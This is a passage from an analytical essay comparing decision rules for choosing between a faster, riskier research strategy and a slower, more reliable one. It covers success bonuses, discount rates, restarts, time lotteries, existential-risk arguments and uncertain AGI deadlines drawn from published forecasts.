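C is the total cost. The function u falls as C rises but stays between Umin and Umax. K is a fixed bonus for success. The best plan has the highest expected U.

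Success has priority if K is larger than Umax − Umin. Even the slowest success then scores at least Umin + K, which is more than the best possible failure can score. This priority applies to single outcomes and not to gambles, so a planner can still prefer a fast plan with a slightly lower chance of success. Freire and Delgado work out how much lower the chance can be. A plan with success probability P′ can beat one with a higher probability P only if

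P′/P > K/(K + Umax − Umin)

If u runs from 0 to 1, a bonus of 1 means that a plan needs at least a 50% chance of success to compete with one that is certain to succeed. With a bonus above 89, a plan with an 89% chance can never beat one with a 90% chance, whatever their values of u. The planner can therefore choose how to trade chance of success against u without knowing the details of the problem, which is impossible with a penalty.

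Fast's chance of success is exactly half of Slow's. It follows that anyone with a bonus of 1 or more must choose Slow, however impatient they are. A smaller bonus leaves room for Fast. Let u(t) be e^(−0.1t), so that u loses about a tenth of its value each year, and let a strategy that never succeeds have a u of 0:

- Fast: 0.286 + 0.4K
- Slow: 0.194 + 0.8K

Fast is better if K is below about 0.23. With no bonus at all, the rule is ordinary discounting.

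The bonus is the same no matter when success comes, which is a drawback for anyone in a hurry. If K is 2, an 80% chance of success in a thousand years beats a 40% chance tomorrow. Delay can reduce utility by at most the full range of u, and under the exponential formula most of that reduction happens in the first 20 or 30 years. GUBS therefore suits a planner for whom a very late success is still far better than none, but it is a poor fit for research that has to finish before a particular event.

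Freire and Delgado tested GUBS on a grid version of the river, 5 columns wide and 100 rows long. The success-first rule always led to the bridge, at a cost of 201 steps. With K at 1, the GUBS plans had a more than 96% chance of crossing at every strength of current they tried, and used the bridge only in the strongest. In that current, however, GUBS gave a lower chance of success for the same average cost than a penalty or a discount did. They attribute this to the shape of u, which makes the planner risk-averse about cost.

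### Why time already spent can change the best plan

Under GUBS, the best next step can depend on how long the work has already taken. Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, show why for the exponential u. If C years have already passed, a plan that takes no account of the past is worth

e^(−λC) × A + K × P

where λ is the rate at which u falls, A is what the plan's u would be worth if it started from zero, and P is its chance of success. The first term shrinks as C grows, but the second does not change. The longer the work has gone on, the less further delay matters compared with the chance of success.

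Suppose K is 2, λ is 0.1, and a team can either finish now with an 80% chance of success or work for ten more years for a 90% chance. At the start, finishing now is worth 2.40 and continuing is worth 2.13, so the team should finish. After 20 years of work the values are 1.71 and 1.84, so the team should continue. Continuing becomes the better choice after about eight and a half years. Freire and colleagues prove that there is always a point after which the best plan is to maximise the chance of success and consider time only when the chances are equal.

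This follows from the assumption that a tenth year of waiting hurts more than a thirtieth, though it looks like the sunk-cost fallacy, the habit of continuing with something because of the time or effort already put into it. People who reject that assumption need a different u.

### Setting the bonus from a required chance of success

Few funders could say what K should be, but many could name the lowest chance of success they would accept. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2025), in *Compromis entre sécurité et efficacité*, derive a bonus from that number. Let R be the required probability and P* the highest probability that any plan can achieve. Let S be the average u of the successful outcomes under the safest plan, and B the best average that any plan can achieve over its successes. If Umin is 0, a plan that misses the requirement is worth less than R(B + K), and the safest plan is worth P*(S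 + K). The safest plan is therefore better than every plan that misses the requirement if

K > (R × B − P* × S)/(P* − R)

The best plan under such a bonus must meet the requirement, because otherwise the safest plan would beat it. A planner who doesn't know B can instead use the value of u for the quickest conceivable success, which makes the bonus larger and keeps the guarantee.

Suppose the funder requires a 50% chance and the only options are Fast and Slow, each run to the end. With the same u as before, B is 0.714, P* is 0.8 and S is 0.243, so the formula gives a bonus of 0.54. A bonus of 0.23 would be enough to make Slow the better choice. The formula gives a larger bonus than this case needs because it compares the safest plan with a hypothetical plan that is as fast as the fastest one and only just misses the requirement.

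Roche and colleagues found the same caution in plans for crossing a river 15 rows long. The plans met the requirement every time, but were less efficient than the best plan that would have met it. The walker also never swam from row 14, the last row before the bridge. With a requirement above about 98%, a walker who had already taken the 12 steps to row 14 had passed the point after which only the chance of success matters, and so went on to the bridge.

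In *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends*, Roche, Chanel and Watanabe (2026) tested the method on two standard benchmarks, Aircraft Routing and Exploding Blocksworld. The resulting plans had a significantly lower expected cost than those of i-dual, a method that in effect puts success first. They also avoided the bias of Chance-Constrained planning, a rival method that assigns no cost to giving up and so tends to favour plans that fail early.

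A planner can also impose the requirement directly, by choosing the plan with the lowest conditional expected time among those that meet it. Otsubo does this with a cap on the probability of failure. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel's other 2026 paper, on minimising conditional cost, gives an exact method for problems with whole-number costs and a fixed budget. They use firefighting drones to justify leaving out the time spent on failures. If a drone crashes after ten seconds, those seconds did nothing to put out the fire, and the operator cares only about how many drones arrive and how soon.

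They compared their method with the success-first rule on 16 problems. Nine were about a vehicle that may get a flat tyre far from a spare, and seven were about the river. For each problem they averaged over 20 required probabilities:

| Problem | Average reduction in conditional cost | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Flat tyre | 10% to 23% | 60% |
| River | 23% to 50% | 61% |

These reductions come from accepting more failures, and some of the success requirements were very low. In one flat-tyre problem, a plan with a 2% chance of success had a conditional cost of 28.4, compared with 47.1 for the success-first plan, but few operators would want a plan that fails so often. Roche and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison uses the same measure that the new method minimises.

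The direct requirement again rewards a research planner for quitting early, but only down to the required probability. If the funder asks for a 30% chance, the best plan under this rule is to run Fast and abandon it after about five and a half years, when its cumulative chance of success reaches 30%. Quitting then cuts the conditional expected time from 4 years to 2.2 but gives up another ten percentage points of success, which makes sense only if the team has a better use for the time.

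The best plan may also be to choose at random between two strategies. If neither strategy is allowed to stop early, tossing a coin between Fast and Slow gives a 60% chance of success and a conditional expected time of 14.7 years, compared with 20 years for Slow alone. An operator who sends out hundreds of drones can easily use such a mixture, but a funder with one programme would have to justify letting a coin toss decide its strategy.

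### When a fresh attempt can replace a failed one

Some failures end only the attempt, and the planner can start again with a new and unrelated idea. The expected total time is then finite. Let L be the average length of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds, and p its chance of success. The planner spends L on the first attempt and, with probability 1 − p, is back at the start:

T = L + (1 − p) × T, which gives T = L/p

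This is a shorter way of writing the restart average that Hansen and colleagues use for algorithms.

Suppose a laboratory has many ideas like Fast, each with an independent 0.4 probability of being workable, and abandons any attempt that has not succeeded after 4 years. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.4 × (1 − e^(−1)), or 0.253. Attempts on unworkable ideas take the full 4 years, and attempts on workable ones take 2.53 years on average, so the mean length is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2.53, or 3.41 years. The laboratory needs about four attempts on average to succeed, and the expected total time is 3.41/0.253, or about 13.5 years.

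With an equally good supply of ideas like Slow, the laboratory would need about 30 years to succeed, even if it abandoned each attempt at the best time, around year 26. Five attempts like Fast fit into 20 years and have a 77% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 51% for a single run of Slow. Fast is therefore the better strategy if the laboratory can retry independently, although it is weaker in a single attempt.

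The result depends on when the laboratory gives up on an attempt:

| Years before abandoning an attempt | Expected total time | With a year of preparation per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 years | 22.1 years |
| 2 | 11.6 years | 18.0 years |
| 4 | 13.5 years | 17.4 years |
| 8 | 17.9 years | 20.8 years |

If a new team could start at full speed on the day the old one stopped, shorter attempts would always look better, because an idea like Fast is most likely to succeed early on, before the lack of results makes it doubtful. But if every attempt first needs a year of preparation, the best time limit is a little over three years.

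The formula is wrong if the first failure rules out any further attempt. In Kolobov and colleagues' Everest example, the climbers cannot average their results over several ascents. The chance of success then stays at p, and the planner needs one of the rules for permanent failure.

It is also wrong if the attempts share a cause of failure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the whole line of research is misguided, and that otherwise each idea has an 80% chance of being workable. A single attempt still has a 25.3% chance of success, but five attempts now have a 49% chance of at least one success instead of 77%. No number of attempts can raise that chance above 50%, so the expected total time is infinite.

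The 4-year limit deals with unrecognized dead ends, because the team stops anyway, but it does not help when a failure is mistaken for a success. If that happens to one failed attempt in five, the laboratory has a 37% chance of stopping at a false success, which lowers its chance of ever finding a real one to 63%. This matters for any field without a reliable test of success, such as alignment.

### Which rule suits which situation

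| Situation | Rule | Result for Fast and Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Failure is too bad to price, and delay costs little | Highest chance of success, with time as a tie-breaker | Slow |
| The planner can say how long a wait for certain success would be worth | Finite penalty D for failure | Fast if D is between 4 and 36 years, Slow if it is longer |
| Any success is better than any failure, even a very late one, but some probability is worth trading for speed | GUBS, with a bonus K larger than the range of u | Slow |
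| A funder sets a minimum chance of success, and time spent on failures costs little | Lowest conditional expected time among plans that meet the minimum | Fast if 40% is enough, otherwise Slow or a lottery between them |
| Fresh, independent attempts can replace failed ones, and people can recognise a success | Mean length of an attempt divided by its chance of success | About 13.5 years for ideas like Fast, about 30 for ideas like Slow |
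| A success loses value at a steady yearly rate | Discounted value | Depends on the rate |
| A success counts only before a certain date | Chance of success by that date | Fast until just after year 15, then Slow |

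## Pricing delay with a discount rate

A discount rate turns a whole success curve into a single number. Suppose that failure is worth nothing and that a success at time t is worth e^(−rt) times as much as an immediate one, where r is the discount rate. A strategy's discounted value is then

V = P × E[e^(−rT) | success]

P is the probability of eventual success, and T is the date of success. The second factor is the average discounted value of a success, counting only the successful cases. Quitting early can improve the conditional expected time, but it cannot raise V, because even a very late success adds something to V.

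If success is impossible for the first m years and then takes a further τ years on average at a constant rate, the second factor is e^(−rm)/(1 + rτ). The preparation time contributes e^(−rm), and averaging e^(−rt) over the exponential wait that follows gives 1/(1 + rτ). For the two running examples:

- Fast: V = 0.4/(1 + 4r)
- Slow: V = 0.8 × e^(−5r)/(1 + 15r)

| Discount rate | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
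| 0% | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 1% | 0.385 | 0.662 |
| 3% | 0.357 | 0.475 |
| 5% | 0.333 | 0.356 |
| 6% | 0.323 | 0.312 |
| 10% | 0.286 | 0.194 |

A value of 0.475 means the planner would be equally happy with a 47.5% chance of success today. Slow is better than Fast at discount rates below about 5.7% a year and worse at higher rates.

That threshold depends on the schedule. In the formula, r is always multiplied by a length of time, so multiplying every duration by some factor has the same effect as multiplying the rate by that factor. If both teams take 1.6 times as long as they expect, as the thesis students did, the ranking flips at about 3.5%. A funder who discounts at 4% would then choose Fast instead of Slow.

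### How much delay a better chance is worth

The trade-off is easiest to see when each strategy has a fixed date. Let A succeed with probability pA at time tA, and let B succeed with a higher probability pB at a later time tB. They are equally good when pA × e^(−r·tA) = pB × e^(−r·tB). Taking logarithms gives the *break-even delay*, the extra waiting time that exactly cancels the gain in probability:

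tB − tA = ln(pB/pA)/r

Doubling the chance of success is worth 23 years of delay at 3%, 69 years at 1% and 693 years at 0.1%.

At a given discount rate, the delay worth accepting for a higher chance of success depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. At 3%, going from a 1% chance to a 2% chance is worth 23 years of delay, and so is going from 40% to 80%. Going from 80% to 81% is worth only five months, although it is also a gain of one percentage point.

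Many people would wait longer than five months for that last point, perhaps because they see failure as a loss, not just the absence of a gain. The formula can include this by subtracting a fixed loss for failure, which ranks strategies the same way as adding an equal bonus for success, as GUBS does. Near the threshold, even a small loss can change the ranking. At 6%, Fast is slightly ahead, but Slow ranks higher if a failure does more than about 2.7% as much harm as an immediate success does good.

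### Why the average date misleads

Using average dates in the break-even formula gives a discount-rate threshold that is too low. Fast succeeds after 4 years on average and Slow after 20, so the formula implies that doubling the probability of success offsets the 16-year delay at any rate below about 4.3%. The correct threshold is 5.7%. At 5%, a planner using average dates would value Fast at 0.327 and Slow at 0.294, and would wrongly choose Fast.

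Discounting at the average success date undervalues a strategy whose date is uncertain, because e^(−rt) falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Suppose one strategy is certain to succeed in year 10, and another is certain to succeed but equally likely to do so in year 1 or year 19. Both have an average date of year 10, but at a discount rate of 5% a year the first is worth 0.607 and the second 0.669, about as much as certain success in year 8. Moving success from year 10 to year 1 adds 0.345, while moving it to year 19 subtracts only 0.220.

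Slow's success dates are widely spread, so discounting from its average date undervalues it. At a 5% discount rate, its successes are worth as much on average as a success just after year 16. The third strategy in section one also has an 80% chance of success, but it can succeed only in year 20. At the same rate it is worth 0.294, less than Fast.

*Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020) studies *time lotteries*, gambles in which the prize is fixed and only its date is uncertain. Anyone who maximises expected discounted value at a constant rate must prefer the random date to a fixed date equal to its average. *Supplement to "Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience"* (DeJarnette and colleagues, 2020) proves that this holds for all convex discount functions and only for those. A discount function is convex if each further year of delay reduces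 the prize's value by no more than the year before.

They also prove that no discount function can give the opposite preference at every date. Such a function would have to fall by at least as much each year as the year before, so it would eventually drop below zero, but a success never has a negative value. A planner can still prefer a fixed date in some period. For example, if a success stopped counting after year 12, certain success in year 10 would beat a gamble in which success is equally likely to come in year 1 or year 19. But the supplement shows that a fixed date can be better than an even chance of one period earlier or later for only finitely many dates.

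### What people choose

When DeJarnette and colleagues offered people such choices with real rewards, almost all went against the prediction at least once. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021), a theoretical paper on ways of ranking random quantities, reports that over five choices, 2.9% of participants always favoured the riskier dates, 12.4% always favoured the safer ones, and the other 85% or so did some of each.

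Someone who tossed a coin for each of the five choices would have about a 3% chance of favouring the riskier date in all of them, so the 2.9% could consist of people who answered at random. The 12.4% is more informative because it is about four times what coin-tossing would produce. *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries* (2022) cites earlier work by Chesson and Viscusi and by Onay and Öncüler that found a similar dislike of uncertain dates, though only in some situations.

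Economists could respond by changing the model so that people may dislike uncertain dates. But DeJarnette and colleagues prove that, across a very broad class of models, anyone who prefers the fixed date even once must also violate *stochastic impatience*. This is the principle that, when a gamble has two possible prizes and two possible dates, people prefer to pair the larger prize with the earlier date.

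A simple case shows why the two conflict. Take someone who discounts money at 5% a year. For this person, $64 is as good as $100 nine years later. Now offer two gambles:

- A: an even chance of $100 in year 1 or $64 in year 10
- B: an even chance of $64 in year 1 or $100 in year 10

Someone who is stochastically impatient prefers A, which pairs the larger prize with the earlier date. Since $64 in year 10 is as good as $100 in year 19, A is as good as an even chance of $100 in year 1 or year 19. Likewise, $64 in year 1 is as good as $100 in year 10, so B is as good as $100 in year 10 for certain. Someone who prefers the certain date to the random one therefore has to choose B, which violates stochastic impatience.

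DeJarnette and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this conclusion. One keeps stochastic impatience but gives up part of the *independence* axiom, which says that replacing one outcome of a gamble with an equally good one leaves the gamble equally good. The axiom would apply only when both outcomes are prizes that arrive on the same date. The argument above then fails at the step that replaces $64 in year 10 with $100 in year 19.

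The other way gives up stochastic impatience. The planner computes each outcome's discounted value z, then applies a second function to z before averaging. Suppose this function is 1 − e^(−3z), which rises quickly at first and then levels off. At a 5% discount rate, certain success in year 10 now scores 0.838 and the even chance of success in year 1 or year 19 scores 0.814, so the planner prefers the certain date.

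This second function also changes the choice between Fast and Slow. At 6%, ordinary discounting slightly favours Fast, but under the new function Slow scores 0.498 and Fast 0.359, even though Slow's date is much less certain. The function reduces the difference between an early success and a late one, but both remain far better than failure, so Slow's higher chance of success counts for more.

Another kind of caution about dates does not work when a strategy can fail. *Monotone additive statistics* shows that people can dislike uncertain dates and still have *stationary* preferences, meaning that adding the same delay to two options never changes which one they prefer. One such rule ranks gambles by (1/a) × ln E[e^(aT)], where a is positive and a lower score is better. If a is 0.05, the even chance of year 1 or year 19 is as bad as certain success in about year 12. But if success might never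 come, the score is infinite, as is the plain average time, so the rule cannot compare Fast with Slow.

### Whether planners should follow the participants

Whether the experiment is a reason to abandon discounting depends partly on how convincing stochastic impatience is. *Stochastic impatience and the separation of time and risk preferences* (Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva, 2025) examines what the principle rules out. In ordinary discounted utility, a single number determines both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. Many models in macroeconomics and finance use separate numbers, because observed behaviour suggests that people are more averse to risk than to unevenness.

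Dillenberger and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two offers. The first gives an even chance of a permanent 20% rise in consumption starting today or a permanent 10% rise starting next year. The second gives an even chance of a permanent 10% rise starting today or a permanent 20% rise starting next year. Stochastic impatience means preferring the first offer. But that offer includes both the best of the four outcomes (20% today) and the worst (10% next year), while the second has the two in between. A person who dislikes risk enough will therefore take the second offer.

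In the most widely used of these models, by Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, the principle holds only if κ ≤ α < 1 or 1 < α ≤ κ, where α is the person's aversion to risk and κ is their aversion to uneven consumption. In a well-known paper, Bansal and Yaron set α to 10 and κ to about 0.67, which leads to the second offer. In every application that Dillenberger and colleagues know of, α is above both κ and 1, which violates the principle. They also prove more generally that the principle limits how far the two aversions can differ in either direction.

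If someone takes the second offer, economists can tell, without estimating either number, that the person's aversion to risk must differ substantially from their aversion to unevenness. Anyone who finds stochastic impatience compelling also has an objection to much of modern finance theory. Dillenberger and colleagues think existing evidence supports the principle as a description of behaviour, and cite an experiment by Lanier, Miao and others with assets that paid out on different dates.

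If people obey stochastic impatience and also dislike uncertain dates, no model in the broad class describes them. That is strong evidence against discounted utility as a description of how people choose, but much weaker evidence about how a research funder ought to choose, because the theory gives random dates only a tiny advantage when the periods are short. At 5% a year, an even chance of payment a month early or a month late is worth more than payment on the expected day, but by less than 0.001%. Any small convenience in knowing the date would outweigh that. With a spread of nine years either way, the advantage is 10%, but laboratory experiments can't keep participants waiting that long.

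Ordinary caution about money also explains the choices poorly. The 2020 supplement shows that in the Epstein–Zin model, the risk aversion needed to prefer a fixed date grows without limit as the prize shrinks. Laboratory prizes are tiny compared with a participant's lifetime consumption. The participants may have liked knowing when the money would come, or ignored a difference too small to matter.

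A funder may also value a known date because it lets a health service train staff before a treatment arrives, or a regulator prepare rules. The funder should then add the value of being prepared to the value of success, which may reduce the advantage Slow gets from its spread of dates. Without such a reason, or a deadline that falls among the possible dates, a funder who chose the fixed date in the 5% example would give up about a tenth of the project's value only to be certain of the date.

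### Reasons to discount at all

People can discount a future success for several reasons, and each reason supports a different rate. *Pure time preference* means giving less weight to a benefit merely because it comes later. Many philosophers object that the date of a person's suffering does not affect how much it matters. At a pure rate of 3%, one life today would outweigh three million lives 500 years from now. Defenders of a positive rate reply that people do care more about the near future, and that governments answer to the people alive now. They add that distant generations could be so numerous that, if they counted fully, present people would owe them almost everything.

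A delayed success can also lose its value because a rival may solve the problem first or the disease may die out. If such events occur at a constant rate h per year, a success planned for year t is still useful with probability e^(−ht), which is the same formula as discounting at the rate h. Even a planner who rejects pure time preference should therefore discount for this risk. Setting a separate deadline to cover the same risk would count it twice. *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025) confirms that this kind of discounting also favours a random date over a fixed date equal to its average.

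The beneficiaries may also die before the success comes. Suppose that only people alive today count, that their ages are spread evenly from 0 to 80, and that everyone dies at 80. The share still alive then falls linearly from 100% now to zero in year 80. If a success is valued at the share still alive when it comes, Slow scores 0.60 and Fast 0.38. Because the decline is linear, the average date of success is a fair summary of the possible dates, as long as they all fall within 80 years. A strategy that succeeds after 40 years needs twice the chance of success to match one that succeeds immediately.

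Economists often add a growth term to the discount rate, because extra money is worth less to richer people. If incomes grow by 2% a year and each 1% of growth lowers the value of extra money by 1.5%, the term adds 3 percentage points to the rate. This makes sense for research that mainly raises incomes, but it is harder to apply to research that prevents deaths, because a life does not obviously become less valuable as people get richer.

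For these reasons, reasonable people can disagree about whether the rate should be 0.1% or 6%. They disagree partly about facts, such as how likely a rival is to succeed. Their disagreement about pure time preference is moral, so better forecasts will not settle it.

### When almost no delay is too long

In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out what follows if future people count as much as present ones and humanity could last for billions of years. He took the view of a *total utilitarian*, who wants the sum of wellbeing across all lives to be as large as possible. He first estimated how many possible lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If about 10^10 people could live around each star, each century of delay in settling them would lose 10^23 possible lives, or more than ten trillion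 per second. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^38 lives per century.

Bostrom concluded that a total utilitarian should put safety first, even though these numbers seem to be a reason to pursue technological progress as fast as possible. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of another disaster that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential. Such a disaster would take away nearly all of the billions of years that could have followed, far more than the few decades lost to a delay of that length. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

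The enormous number of lives at stake cancels out of this comparison, because it multiplies the losses from delay and from disaster equally. The result depends instead on how long the future could last. If the value of success fell in a straight line to zero over a billion years, doubling the chance of success would justify a delay of up to half a billion years, so Slow would beat Fast under any realistic schedule.

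The table shows how long a delay would cancel an increase in the chance of an immediate success from 80% to 81%:

| How the planner values later success | Break-even delay |
|---|---|
| Discount rate of 3% | 5 months |
| Only people alive today count, as in the example above | 1 year |
| Discount rate of 1% | 15 months |
| Discount rate of 0.1% | 12 years |
| Value falls in a straight line over a billion years | 12 million years |

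Bostrom's argument depends on a moral view that adds up value across people and does not discount it by date, although he thought the argument could hold with some discounting. It would fail with a constant discount rate of 1% a year, which gives almost no weight to anything more than a thousand years away.

Bostrom also pointed out that the conclusion changes on *person-affecting* views, which count only what happens to people who exist now or will come to exist. On such a view, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short and not because it prevents possible people from existing. If nobody alive today could live to see the stars settled, people would lose an average of about 40 years of life in a sudden extinction. He judged that reducing the risk of extinction would then be very important but would not override everything else.

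Speed matters more on this view if new technology could greatly extend the lives of people now alive. They could lose those extra years to an existential disaster, or they could die of old age before the technology arrives. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to balance safety against speed. Bostrom returned to this problem in 2026 with a model of how long to wait.

Critics of the total utilitarian argument have questioned its assumption that humanity will probably last for billions of years if it survives the present danger. Suppose that other disasters have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation every year, forever, and that nobody can change this. The expected future is about a thousand years long. The risk has the same effect as a 0.1% discount rate, so the extra percentage point in the table is worth 12 years of delay rather than 12 million. By this argument, a higher long-run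 risk makes surviving any single danger less valuable.

Defenders answer that the risk may fall. A civilisation spread across many stars would be hard to destroy in one disaster, and humanity may learn to control its most dangerous technologies. Even a 1% chance of a safe future lasting a billion years would add 10 million years to the expected length of the future, far more than the thousand years in the critics' example. The argument then depends on an unlikely but enormously valuable outcome. Some philosophers accept this, while others think a theory is flawed if small chances of vast benefits decide every choice.

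A more practical objection is that delaying a research programme does not necessarily delay the settlement of space, and raising its chance of success does not necessarily lower existential risk by the same amount. If Slow doubled the chance of a cure for one disease, the relevant harm from waiting would be the deaths of patients in the meantime. Bostrom's exchange rate applies only to the extent that a project's success changes humanity's chance of survival.

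Planners who are unsure of the rate should average each strategy's value across the possible rates, rather than average the rates. Suppose the yearly chance of the prize disappearing is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, and there is no other reason to discount. At the average rate of 6%, Fast is slightly better. But Slow has the higher average value, 0.375 against 0.328 for Fast, because it leads by 0.19 if the rate is 2% and trails by only 0.09 if the rate is 10%.

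Moral disagreement is harder to average, because people with different views may also disagree about how much an immediate success is worth. A panel choosing between Fast and Slow can avoid the problem if all its members' rates are on the same side of 5.7%. For example, someone who gives future people full weight and someone who discounts at 3% would both choose Slow.

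## Deadlines that are known, uncertain or movable

A success keeps its full value if it comes by the deadline and has none if it comes later, whereas a discount rate reduces its value gradually. If the planner knows the deadline D, only F(D) matters, which is the height of each success curve on that date. With a deadline at year 10, Fast has a 37% chance of success and Slow has 23%. With a deadline at year 25, Slow has the better chance, at 59% to Fast's 40%.

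Most deadlines are less certain than that. A law may expire on a known day, but nobody knows when a rival will finish or when a company will build an AGI. The planner then has to average each success curve over the possible dates:

chance of success in time = the sum, over every date D, of P(deadline is D) × F(D)

This assumes that the deadline does not depend on how the research goes.

Using the median deadline instead of averaging over the possible dates can lead to choosing the wrong strategy. Suppose the deadline has a 60% chance of falling at year 10 and a 40% chance of falling at year 40. The median is year 10, when Fast is 14 percentage points ahead. But Slow is 32 points ahead at year 40, which is enough to make up for the lower probability of that date. Averaged over both dates, Slow has a 42% chance of success in time and Fast has a 38% chance.

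Relying on the median deadline can also wrongly favour Slow. If the deadline has a 45% chance of falling at year 4 and a 55% chance of falling at year 18, the median is year 18, by which Slow has a 46% chance of success and Fast has 40%. Averaged over both dates, Fast's chance is 33% and Slow's is 26%, because Slow cannot succeed by year 4.

### Why a random deadline works like a discount rate

Like the risk that a rival gets there first, a deadline with a constant hazard rate λ works as a discount rate, because a success at time t still counts with probability e^(−λt). Let f(t) be the slope of the success curve at time t. Adding up over all possible dates of success gives

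P(success before the deadline) = ∫ f(t) e^(−λt) dt = P × E[e^(−λT) | success]

The right-hand side is the discounted value V from the previous section, with λ in place of r. Averaging the success curve over the deadline's possible dates gives the same value. That average is ∫ λe^(−λD) F(D) dD, which becomes the integral above after integration by parts.

The ranking of Fast and Slow flips at a discount rate of about 5.7%. A deadline with that hazard rate is on average 1/0.057 years away, or about 18 years. Fast is therefore better if the average time to the deadline is less than about 18 years, and Slow is better if it is longer.

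Using the mean or median date instead of the calculation can favor the wrong strategy. If the mean is 20 years, the median is about 14 years. Fast is ahead at the median, but Slow has the better chance of beating the deadline (36% against 33%). If the mean is 16 years, Slow is ahead at the mean, but Fast has the better chance of beating the deadline (32% against 30%).

The discount rate r and the hazard rate λ add together, because e^(−rt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−(r+λ)t). For a funder who already discounts at 3% a year for other reasons, the preferred strategy changes when the deadline's hazard rate is only 2.7% a year, which means the deadline is about 38 years away on average.

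Under a constant hazard rate, however, the expected wait after ten uneventful years is the same as it was at the start. That may be reasonable for a rival the planner knows nothing about, but few people who forecast AGI believe it. In their forecasts, the probability of arrival usually peaks within a few years and then declines over decades, so the planner has to average over the possible dates instead of using a constant rate.

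### AGI as the deadline

For research meant to make advanced AI safe, the deadline is the day when someone builds a system that could do irreparable harm if it were unsafe. Forecasters have published many dates for something like this, but the events they forecast differ, and so do the conditions they attach:

- The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, estimates when AI systems will be able to replace researchers at AI companies. Its newest forecast, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, is about a "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. All of the forecasters think it will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.
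- Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, had a median of October 2032 for the "first general AI system" in late July 2026. Its definition covers physical skill as well as thinking, since the system must be able to assemble a model car. For a weaker form of general AI, the median was August 2028.
- The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. Their median date was 2050, but on a demanding definition: AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the panel's answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.
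- The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), forecasts "transformative AI", which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038.

If work on both strategies starts in 2026 and each date is taken as a fixed deadline, the chances of success are:

| Forecast | Deadline | Years available | Fast | Slow |
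|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2027 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Metaculus | 2032 | 6 | 31% | 5% |
| Ord | 2038 | 12 | 38% | 30% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 | 24 | 40% | 57% |

Fast leads on the first three dates and Slow on the last. These are single dates, but two forecasters give enough detail for a better comparison.

Ord gives a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within 3 years, 20% within 5 years, 50% by 2038 and 90% within 100 years. If the probability is spread smoothly between those points, Slow has about a 38% chance of succeeding in time and Fast about 34%. Planning only for his median date would therefore lead him to choose Fast, which is the wrong strategy given his own beliefs. The deadline leaves Fast with 85% of its eventual chance of success and Slow with less than half, but Slow's eventual chance is twice as high.

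The other forecaster is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Ord reports Kokotajlo's early 2026 probabilities for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks: 28% during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. Fast then has about a 27% chance of success, and Slow has at most 23%, even if the last 24% means that such AI never arrives. Anyone who shares Kokotajlo's view can choose Fast without settling what happens after the 2030s.

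### How firm the dates are

The newest forecast from the AI Futures Project is largely a response to a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself causes about 80% of the acceleration. Before the study, Kokotajlo was the most bullish of the forecasting group and thought there was a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues published the forecast quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

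The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the same study, is more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at a little under 50%. In another post, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR reported finding none that would stop the acceleration. The extrapolation depends on this finding, but outsiders cannot check it.

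In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam rejects the extrapolation, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much weaker performance on real work than benchmarks suggest. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the short-timeline forecasts imply. Both sets of findings could be correct, because METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks and Naam's data come from messier work. A planner who thinks alignment will become urgent only when AI can do the messy work should put more weight on later dates.

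The forecasts also move a great deal. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2035 during 2025. Then the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) identified a basic weakness in their original method. It extrapolated the length of coding task that AI can complete, but nobody knows how long a task an AI must complete to count as an automated coder, or whether any finite length would be enough.

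A planner who uses a precise milestone must also forecast how long after it safety research stops being useful. Ord kept his definition vague for this reason. Critics told him that AI might be able to take over the world years before or after it doubles the rate of technological progress, and he agreed. But he wants to know when alignment has to be solved, and he knows of no precise test for that date.

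### Acting on a wide range of dates

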